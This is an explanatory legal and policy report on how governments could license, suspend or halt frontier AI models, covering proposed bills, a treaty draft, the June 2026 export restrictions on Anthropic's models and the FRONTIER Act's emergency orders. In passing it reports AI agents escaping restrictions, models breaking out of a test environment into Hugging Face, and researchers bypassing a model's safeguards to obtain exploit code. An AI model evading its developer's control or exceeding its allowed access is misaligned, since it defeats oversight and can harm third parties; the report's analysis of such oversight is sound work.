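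When an AI company is dissolved, a liquidator normally sells its assets to pay creditors, and Halden's most valuable asset may be the weights of the model that led to its dissolution. The government would have to seize or destroy those weights before the sale. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but a company could face dissolution for breaking the pause with a model well short of superintelligence.

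### Safety institutes as licensing regulators

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has proposed compute permits for governments in general. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would turn national AI safety institutes, which now mainly test models and do research, into regulators that grant licences. Data-centre operators would need a licence for a large amount of computing power, and developers would need one before a large training run. A third licence would cover new applications that substantially extend an approved model's abilities. The first two resemble the hardware and training permits in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

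The institutes already employ people who know how to test frontier models, and a new agency could take years to recruit them. But developers have often given these testers access voluntarily, knowing that the testers could not penalise them. If the same people could revoke a licence, Halden's lawyers would probably want to see every document before the testers did. A government could keep more of this cooperation if the institute only tested models and gave expert evidence, while another body decided whether to revoke the licence. Halden would still be somewhat cautious, because the testers would supply the evidence against it.

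*A Narrow Path* describes the powers a regulator should have more fully than the procedure for contesting them. In the UK, for example, Parliament would have to decide whether Halden could appeal to a tribunal on the facts or only ask a judge to check whether the regulator had acted lawfully.

ControlAI has since drafted the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would prohibit superintelligence in the UK and restrict its precursors. The law firm Pinsent Masons has described a private member's bill with similar aims, which would enforce its ban with new criminal offences, large fines and prison terms. The firm adds that private members' bills very rarely become law. A court would decide any criminal charges and require strong proof, which protects the accused but makes prosecution poorly suited to an urgent halt.

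### A treaty under which states judge one another

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), aims to limit compute and so postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also move all but very small groups of AI chips to places that inspectors could monitor. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the threshold in the two Senate bills of 2024 and 2025, so Halden's run would be illegal, and no official could grant or revoke a permit for it.

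Under the draft, each government would police the companies on its own territory. At the international level, a technical body would track chips and investigate suspected violations by states. The member states would then decide how to respond to a government that allowed forbidden training, and the possible responses go as far as sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

Halden would deal only with its own government. It would get whatever hearing US law provides, but winning might not help, because a US court that let the run continue could put the United States in breach of the treaty. To prevent this, Congress would have to write the treaty's limits into domestic law clearly enough that judges could not allow the run.

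The judges would have an extreme conflict of interest. The countries best able to understand a violation are also competing to build powerful AI, and each could gain from closing a rival's data centres. The optometrists in *Gibson v. Berryhill* were disqualified from judging their competitors because of a much smaller stake.

Nuclear inspection shows how such a division works in practice. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency gather facts and report to a board of 35 governments. After undeclared Iranian nuclear sites became public in 2002, the board took until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance. In 2006 it reported the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a response. The inspectors' findings were credible because they came from technical staff rather than Iran's rivals, but the governments chose when to act on them.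 A frontier training run can finish in a few months, so a treaty that depended on a similar vote would need either inspectors with the power to halt computation immediately or chips that could not start a forbidden run without permission.

### Should one body hold all these powers?

The incidents of summer 2026 are the best argument for a single powerful regulator. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If a regulator then had to persuade a separate prosecutor, who had to persuade a separate tribunal, the agents could stay loose for weeks longer. The sponsors add that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to stop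 or delay work when safety requires it. Each company currently decides for itself when safety requires this.

Another reason to have one body both prosecute and decide is that split enforcement needs two teams that understand frontier training. A single body also makes it clear whom to blame. If a released model helped someone make a pathogen, the Under Secretary in Romney's bill could not claim that a tribunal had prevented the office from acting.

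The need to act quickly justifies letting one official stop a training run immediately, but not letting the same official decide later whether the company keeps its licence. Aviation law separates the two decisions. A grounding takes effect at once, and an outside body rules on the emergency within five days. The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer, because a second body without its own experts would tend to accept whatever the first one told it.

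Clear responsibility also gives an official a reason to refuse too many licenses, because the official will be blamed for a disaster but not for a useful model that never appeared. If the official's department also exists to help the industry, there is pressure to approve too many. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and Romney's bill states that the government should address extreme risks while keeping the country's advantage over foreign adversaries.

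In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, because critics doubted that it could do both honestly. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and much of its promotional work passed to what is now the Energy Department. The 2025 bill would give AI testing to that department, which also works with AI companies on supercomputers and research. While the department only tests and reports, the conflict between promoting AI and assessing it could make its reports too favourable. If Congress later gave it the power to refuse a licence, the same conflict would affect its licensing decisions.

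One body can safely hold more power when someone else can easily undo its mistakes. If the Under Secretary wrongly delays a model, Halden loses months of sales but may recover. A later court victory would restore very little if a secretary wrongly dissolved the company. A judge could decide a dissolution case from the start without putting the public at risk, provided an injunction kept the computers off in the meantime.

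## The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market, although Congress had passed no AI licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which govern the goods and technologies companies may send abroad or share with foreign citizens. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was already fighting the administration in court over a separate penalty. The restriction lasted 18 days and is the closest the United States has come to suspending a frontier AI licence.

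### From a voluntary check to an export ban

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary check on powerful models. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee et al., 2026) explains that officials had 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability. The National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners received it. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, but Trump called off its signing at the last moment. The final order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

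A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

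At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

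Lutnick's general reason, according to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, was his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That fear had some basis, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The dispute was over whether the Amazon technique gave Fable's users any of that ability. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that several could identify the same flaws and every one it tried could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

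Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on the Monday, and talks continued for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define either condition.

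On June 26 OpenAI also held back a model, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said publicly that the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. It adds that officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Developers outside the talks therefore cannot read the terms on which the government may ask them to delay a release.

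### Why Anthropic got no hearing

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that lists it. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that the company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department does not publish these letters and often uses them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Using one to cut off every foreign citizen was new.

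Such a letter needs no hearing because Congress exempted export control from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code provides that functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are not subject to sections 551, 553 to 559, or 701 to 706 of title 5. Those sections contain nearly every protection Halden could claim in a permit case, including the separation of functions, the limits on private lobbying and the written warning under section 558(c). Sections 701 to 706 contain the ordinary right to arbitrary-and-capricious review in court.

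The export law requires a hearing on the record before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, and those penalties include revoking an export licence. A company accused of breaching a licence for Fable would therefore have had a hearing before losing it as a punishment. Anthropic had no licence, because it had not needed one until that Friday. Lutnick created a new requirement instead of punishing a violation, so he could stop the company's business with less procedure than the law requires for a fine. Anthropic could not realistically force a hearing by ignoring the letter, since a wilful violation of export law can carry up to 20 years in prison.

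Anthropic could still seek some review, most of it inside the government. It could apply for an export licence, but the Defense Department, which Anthropic was suing, helps review those applications. The Commerce Department's regulations also let companies ask an Under Secretary to reconsider many of its actions, but here he would have been reviewing a letter from his own superior.

A court could still hear a constitutional claim, because judges assume that Congress has left such claims open unless it clearly says otherwise. It could also hear a claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but that is much harder to win than an ordinary challenge. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Commerce's listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company it had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court held that the exemption ruled out ordinary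 review and that the company would have to show that Commerce had violated a clear statutory limit.

### Did export law reach the models at all?

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal-technology platform on Fable, tried this route. It sued on June 23 and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), was that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to stop.

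Legion had respectable arguments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that a customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, but he imposed a worldwide requirement that covered civilians such as a Canadian paralegal.

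These points might win an ordinary case, but Legion had to show that Commerce had broken a clear limit set by Congress, and a department's old advisory opinions don't qualify. The text of the statute offers a better argument. Lutnick cited section 4817, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes several departments and public comment. The official in charge of export controls later testified that no interagency review had preceded the letter. Commerce could answer that the government had identified AI more generally years before, and no court appears to have decided whether that would be enough.

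### One department in nearly every role

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified before a House committee in July. His testimony, as reported by S&P Global (2026), gives the best public account of who did what. Kessler would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. He insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in Commerce.

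On this account, a private company supplied the first evidence, one part of Commerce assessed it, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick acted as both prosecutor and judge. He then negotiated the terms of Anthropic's return and decided when it had met them. Nobody outside the department had to agree at any stage. When he lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

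Amazon's role would have been a problem in a formal hearing. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it also develops competing models. These interests conflict, though its researchers may simply have reported a flaw, as responsible researchers should. Even so, a judge in an on-the-record case would have put any private communication with the decision-maker into the record and let Anthropic respond. Anthropic instead had to work out which report had caused the order.

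The negotiations raise a different concern, which is that an official who can keep a product off the market may ask for things that no law requires. An adjudicator who finds no violation has to let the company go. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. These promises may well make the public safer. Anthropic describes them partly as a continuation of existing work, while Spencer Fane says Anthropic made them in exchange for restoration.

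The best defence of Commerce's procedure is the need for speed. If a bypass really had given foreign spies Mythos's abilities, every hour would have mattered, and holding a hearing first would have made no sense. That argument is weaker for the 18 days that followed. Under the aviation rules, a pilot grounded when Anthropic received its letter could have contested the emergency until June 14, and an outside board would have had to rule by June 19. Anthropic's main evidence was that weaker models could do the same things, which is the sort of claim an independent tester could check within a week.

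### Had the government already made up its mind?

The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended that refusal on February 26. The next day, Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and directed his department to label it a supply-chain risk, a category for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with government systems.

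Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. On March 26 the judge issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all of these measures while the case continued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the final decision, issued on August 27, held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it notice and a chance to respond, and given reasons that appeared to be a pretext.

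The judgment also describes one official acting as both negotiator and risk assessor. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. His four-page memo, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access its models once the military had installed them. The judge thought the company could easily have corrected this mistake if anyone had shown it the memo first. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

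The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and a challenge to that designation has to go directly to the appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which differs from the San Francisco judge's on nearly every point:

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
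|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic need a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

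The different wording of the two statutes explains why the courts differed on what counts as a risk, but not why they disagreed about motive, since both were considering the same officials in the same week. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18. Writing two days later in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request.

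Neither court ruled on the June export order. The San Francisco judge considered only material from February and March, and the March injunction expressly left agencies free to take other lawful action. Commerce was a defendant, and the judge held it responsible along with other agencies because some of its offices had removed Anthropic's products after Trump's announcement. Those removals are evidence that Commerce followed the President's instructions in March, but only weak evidence that Lutnick had decided by June to punish the company.

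The ordinary rule against prejudgment would probably not have helped Anthropic either. The *Cinderella* test applies to the person deciding the case, and the hostile statements came from Trump and Hegseth, not Lutnick. A retaliation claim would fit the facts better. The company must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway.

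Anthropic could have argued that the government was targeting it, as Just Security reported some speculated at the time, by pointing to the President's insults, the lack of an explanation, and Commerce's decision to restrict only one company when competing models could reproduce the dangerous result. It could also have cited OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Commerce is not known to have responded with an export order. But export controls concern who may receive a model, and the OpenAI models did their damage during the company's own testing.

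On the public evidence, a retaliation claim over the June order would be harder to win than the one Anthropic won in August over the February penalty. The February penalty came a day after a public statement, and officials accused the company of disloyalty. The June order followed a product launch and a specific technical report, and it was based on what foreign spies might do with the models. Officials had also worked with Anthropic on the June 2 order in the preceding weeks, they asked OpenAI to hold back its own model on June 26, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix. Commerce has not published the risk assessment behind the order, which could make a retaliation claim easier or harder to win.

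### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The government sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who may use it early, and tells the company when it can release the model to everyone. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries about how a president could use the same power. For example, officials could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

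The description is literally true for Anthropic, though only for foreign users. From June 12 to June 30 it needed an official licence to serve them, and it could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell the two groups apart. By contrast, no known order stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited nearly two weeks because officials asked it to. At the House hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler added that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the executive order's voluntary path. That remark makes it hard to regard a request from Commerce as entirely optional.

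The Cato Institute, which opposes AI licensing, thinks the result is worse than a formal regime. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, compares it unfavourably with the US Food and Drug Administration, which he says is slow and sometimes political but has to decide on technical grounds and within limits set by Congress. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no formal appeal, and had to negotiate in private.

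It is reasonable for the government to keep some of its test of hacking ability secret, because if it published the test in full, developers could train their models to pass it and attackers would learn which skills officials fear most. But it could still publish the name of the official who decides, the deadline for a decision and the way to contest it. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would consider how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would score low for added ability. A regulator would want its own version, since companies have an interest in finding that their bypasses are minor.

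On August 3 a group of senators asked the administration which agencies make these decisions and how a company can challenge one. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process, and its draft bill would have a court decide. The Center for American Progress would let the President restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to overrule him. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would bar improvised halts like the one in June.

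## The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, he did not have to prove a particular danger, hear the company's case within a set time or end the restriction by a set date. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to do all three. It would also give the Secretary explicit power to halt the training, release or internal use of a frontier model, and control over most of the steps that follow.

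Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis by the Canary Institute, traces it to a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. The bill does not require a licence to train or release a model. Larger developers must file a statement about their owners and pay a fee, but the bill does not let any official reject the statement on safety grounds. An emergency order is therefore the bill's nearest equivalent to suspending a licence.

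Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the Act more narrowly in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying that it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models.

### What the Secretary has to find

The Secretary may act on finding that a developer's work with a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that this work will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

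- giving help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

In this definition, "imminent" describes the risk rather than the harm. A risk can exist today even if the disaster is years away, so on a literal reading the word excludes almost no existing catastrophic risk. A court might read the definition more narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it refused to apply a broad statutory definition to a woman who had smeared irritants on a rival's doorknob. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself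 be imminent.

The bill also excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main evidence in June, that weaker models could reproduce the disputed exploit, would not satisfy this exclusion. The company would instead have to rely on the phrase "not publicly available" and argue that help from a rival's chatbot is public.

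The Secretary would have to connect Halden's skipped test to a catastrophic risk, since skipping it would not be one in itself. For example, the Secretary could find that the half-trained model could probably help someone build a biological weapon and that Halden had no safeguards against this. Without the test result, the danger would be harder to prove or rule out.

### An order served on March 1

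If the Secretary reaches that view, he or she can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before making the full finding. Normally Halden would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and promptly offer Halden the chance to fix the problem afterwards.

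The table shows the slowest timetable the bill allows, in which Halden waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and the Secretary uses all the time available.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | March 4 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | March 11 | Last day for Halden to apply for a hearing |
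| 40 | April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
| 135 | July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Halden could gain a little by applying sooner. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes before day 45. If Halden applied on March 2, the Secretary would have to decide by April 1, and the provisional order would end by April 8. Halden's run needed only five more weeks on March 1, so the halt could still last that long.

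To issue a final order, the Secretary must make the full written finding while the provisional order is still in force. The Secretary must also have decided Halden's application for a hearing, unless Halden let the ten days pass without applying. If Halden did not apply, the Secretary could issue a final order as early as March 12, and Halden could go to court sooner. But the Secretary could still wait until April 15, and Halden would have given up its only hearing inside the department.

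A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill does not limit the number of renewals or require a further hearing. With three full renewals, Halden's model would be idle for 405 days. By then a newer model would probably have overtaken it, and the suspension would have harmed Halden about as much as a revocation.

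The Secretary may limit an order to certain users or purposes, or have it apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could let Halden resume once it ran the skipped test, which would make the order work much like a permit condition. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. A cloud company that knew of the order and kept Halden's chips running would also be violating it.

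### Who hears the objection

The Secretary makes the final decision on whether an emergency order should stand. A hearing officer may run the hearing, but the Secretary chooses that officer. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. The Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

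The bill does not separate the people who build the case from the person who hears it. The official who gathered the evidence against Halden could preside at the hearing, and a colleague who drafted the order could privately advise the Secretary on the result. The Administrative Procedure Act's rules on separate staff and private lobbying would probably not apply, because the bill requires an "expedited hearing" but does not require it to be on the record. A rival developer could therefore telephone the Secretary about Halden during the hearing. Under *Withrow*, combining these roles is not unconstitutional in itself.

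The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the Secretary as bearing "the burden of justifying the order", but the bill requires the Secretary to show only that "adequate evidence" supports it. Nuclear regulators apply the same low standard, but they use it to decide whether an order should take effect before the main hearing. Section 8 does not provide for a later hearing with a higher standard.

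The bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry but sets no such rule for the Secretary or the hearing officer, who would be subject only to general federal ethics law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have already opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry concerns chips, and a department spokesman defended the department's handling of the case. But a Secretary with a financial connection to a chipmaker would face similar questions about an order to halt one of that chipmaker's largest customers.

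An amendment could require a hearing on the record before a judge from outside the department, and bar the staff who investigated the case from advising on the decision. The Secretary could still stop the model immediately, before the hearing.

### No court until the order is final

Apart from some constitutional claims, no court could review or block a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Halden might therefore have to wait until April 15 for a judge to examine the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without replacing it, no judge would ever do so. A halt of 18 days, the length of the restriction on Anthropic, could begin and end without any court considering whether the facts supported it.

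Once the order was final, Halden could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have ten days to set a schedule but no deadline for ruling, and the halt would continue unless the court suspended it. The judge would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, so Halden could lose even if the judge would have decided differently. The loser would have 30 days to appeal.

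*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) suggests that the early weeks of an order could be a constitutional weakness. New York racing officials suspended a trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave them good reason to suspect him. It still ruled for Barchi, because the law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards and he might have served the whole suspension before getting a decision. Section 8 at least sets a deadline, and the government has a far greater interest in stopping a biological weapon than in keeping racing honest. But a decision on day 40 of a 45-day order would come when the order had almost expired, which looks uncomfortably similar to Barchi's situation.

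The exception for constitutional claims may also be too narrow. It covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. Halden might instead claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish it for criticising the administration. Anthropic won on a claim of that kind in August over the Pentagon's measures. A judge might read the exception broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending it to claims about how the Secretary used the power.

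### If Halden keeps training

The Secretary cannot enforce an order alone. The Attorney General has to sue in the same Washington court and show that Halden has violated the order or is about to. The judge must then issue an injunction or similar order. The government does not have to prove, as it usually would, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and that other remedies would be inadequate.

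That wording removes most of the judge's discretion. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court required the federal labour board to meet the traditional test for a preliminary injunction because Congress had not clearly replaced it. Section 8 clearly replaces part of that test. In Halden's case, the parties would argue about whether the company disobeyed the order, not whether the model was dangerous.

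Violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, which the Attorney General would also have to seek in court. This makes the bill fairly safe under *Jarkesy*, because Halden could ask for a jury. But the jury could not reconsider whether a final order was justified. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), when it upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had sold beef above wartime price limits, although the trial court could not consider whether the limits were valid. The dealers could have challenged the limits earlier through a separate procedure that led to a special court. A company under a final order would have a comparable route. But a company prosecuted for breaking a provisional order that had since lapsed might have had no chance to challenge the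 order's factual basis in any court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a deportation case, the Court required some meaningful review of an official decision before the decision could play a critical part in a criminal conviction. Prosecutions over provisional orders are therefore the part of section 8 most likely to fail in court.

### What the Secretary owes the developer

Even with these weaknesses, Halden would get much more from section 8 than Anthropic got in June:

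- Written reasons. Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, list the restrictions and state the conditions for lifting them. A final order must also give the factual basis for the finding and the main reasons for it.
- Access to the evidence. For the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order.
- The burden of proof. The Secretary has to support the order, so Halden does not have to prove that its model is safe.
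- A bar on repeats. After one provisional order, the Secretary cannot issue another over much the same activity unless the facts are materially different.
- A duty to stop. The Secretary must lift an order once Halden meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.
- Notice to Congress. The Secretary must send four committees a copy within three days and report on the use of the power at least twice a year.

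The Secretary must also publish final orders and renewals, with redactions where necessary. Provisional orders are exempt, so the public might hear about the first 45 days only from the developer or a member of Congress.

Providing access to the evidence could be hard if some of it is classified. The bill makes no exception for classified material, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. If evidence against Halden came from an intelligence source, the Secretary would have to disclose it or leave it out. In terrorism cases, courts have sometimes used lawyers with security clearances, and Congress could adopt that method here.

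One safeguard gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for judging these risks. If the department has published such methods, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making the full finding. But the Secretary has no duty to publish any, and no assessment is required without them. Congress could solve this by setting a deadline for publication.

### The clause that rules out other routes

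Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately, without the long wait that applies to provisional orders.

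Whether the clause would have stopped the June restrictions depends on the reason for them, and officials choose what reason to give. Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence users could deploy the models. The clause would apply if he meant an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage, but probably not if he meant ordinary espionage, in which case he could still use export controls. A developer could argue that catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason, but proving it might require the department's internal documents.

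The clause would also do little about informal requests, such as the one OpenAI followed in June when it held back GPT-5.6. A company that agrees to wait has no order to contest, and it may not want to sue a department it has to deal with every month.

*Congress moves at tech pace* suggests that Congress may want to take back some control from the executive branch, and raises the concern that the bill does not explain how Commerce should work with the FBI, the Pentagon and the government's cyber defenders when a model escapes. The clause probably leaves those agencies more freedom to act than this suggests, because it covers limits on a developer's own work with its model. Investigating the escape or shutting down a stray copy on hijacked servers would not limit Halden's work. The agencies would still need a plan for who acts first.

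A President might ignore the clause and claim an inherent power to protect the country. Courts would be most sceptical of that claim, because Congress would have expressly forbidden the action. They have reasoned this way since *Youngstown* (1952), when the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

### Who warns the Secretary

The bill requires every very large developer to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary. A developer is very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the evaluator determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary must consider the referral but does not have to issue an order.

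*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this duty would cover roughly five companies, although the Secretary could halt any frontier developer's model. If Halden were smaller, it would have no such evaluator. It would still have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours about events such as stolen weights or a loss of control over a model, but not about a skipped test. Halden's engineer could send a confidential report as a member of the public, but the Under Secretary would not have to read it, and the bill does not protect the engineer's job.

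The analysis also criticizes the bill for giving the Under Secretary no investigative authority. The bill provides no subpoena or inspection power, but the criticism is too strong for the largest companies, because the Under Secretary could order a special assessment of any of them at any time and see the evaluator's unredacted report and supporting material. The criticism would hold if Halden were smaller. The Secretary could then stop its run but could not compel it to hand over the logs that would show whether the stop was justified.

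### Ordinary breaches go to court

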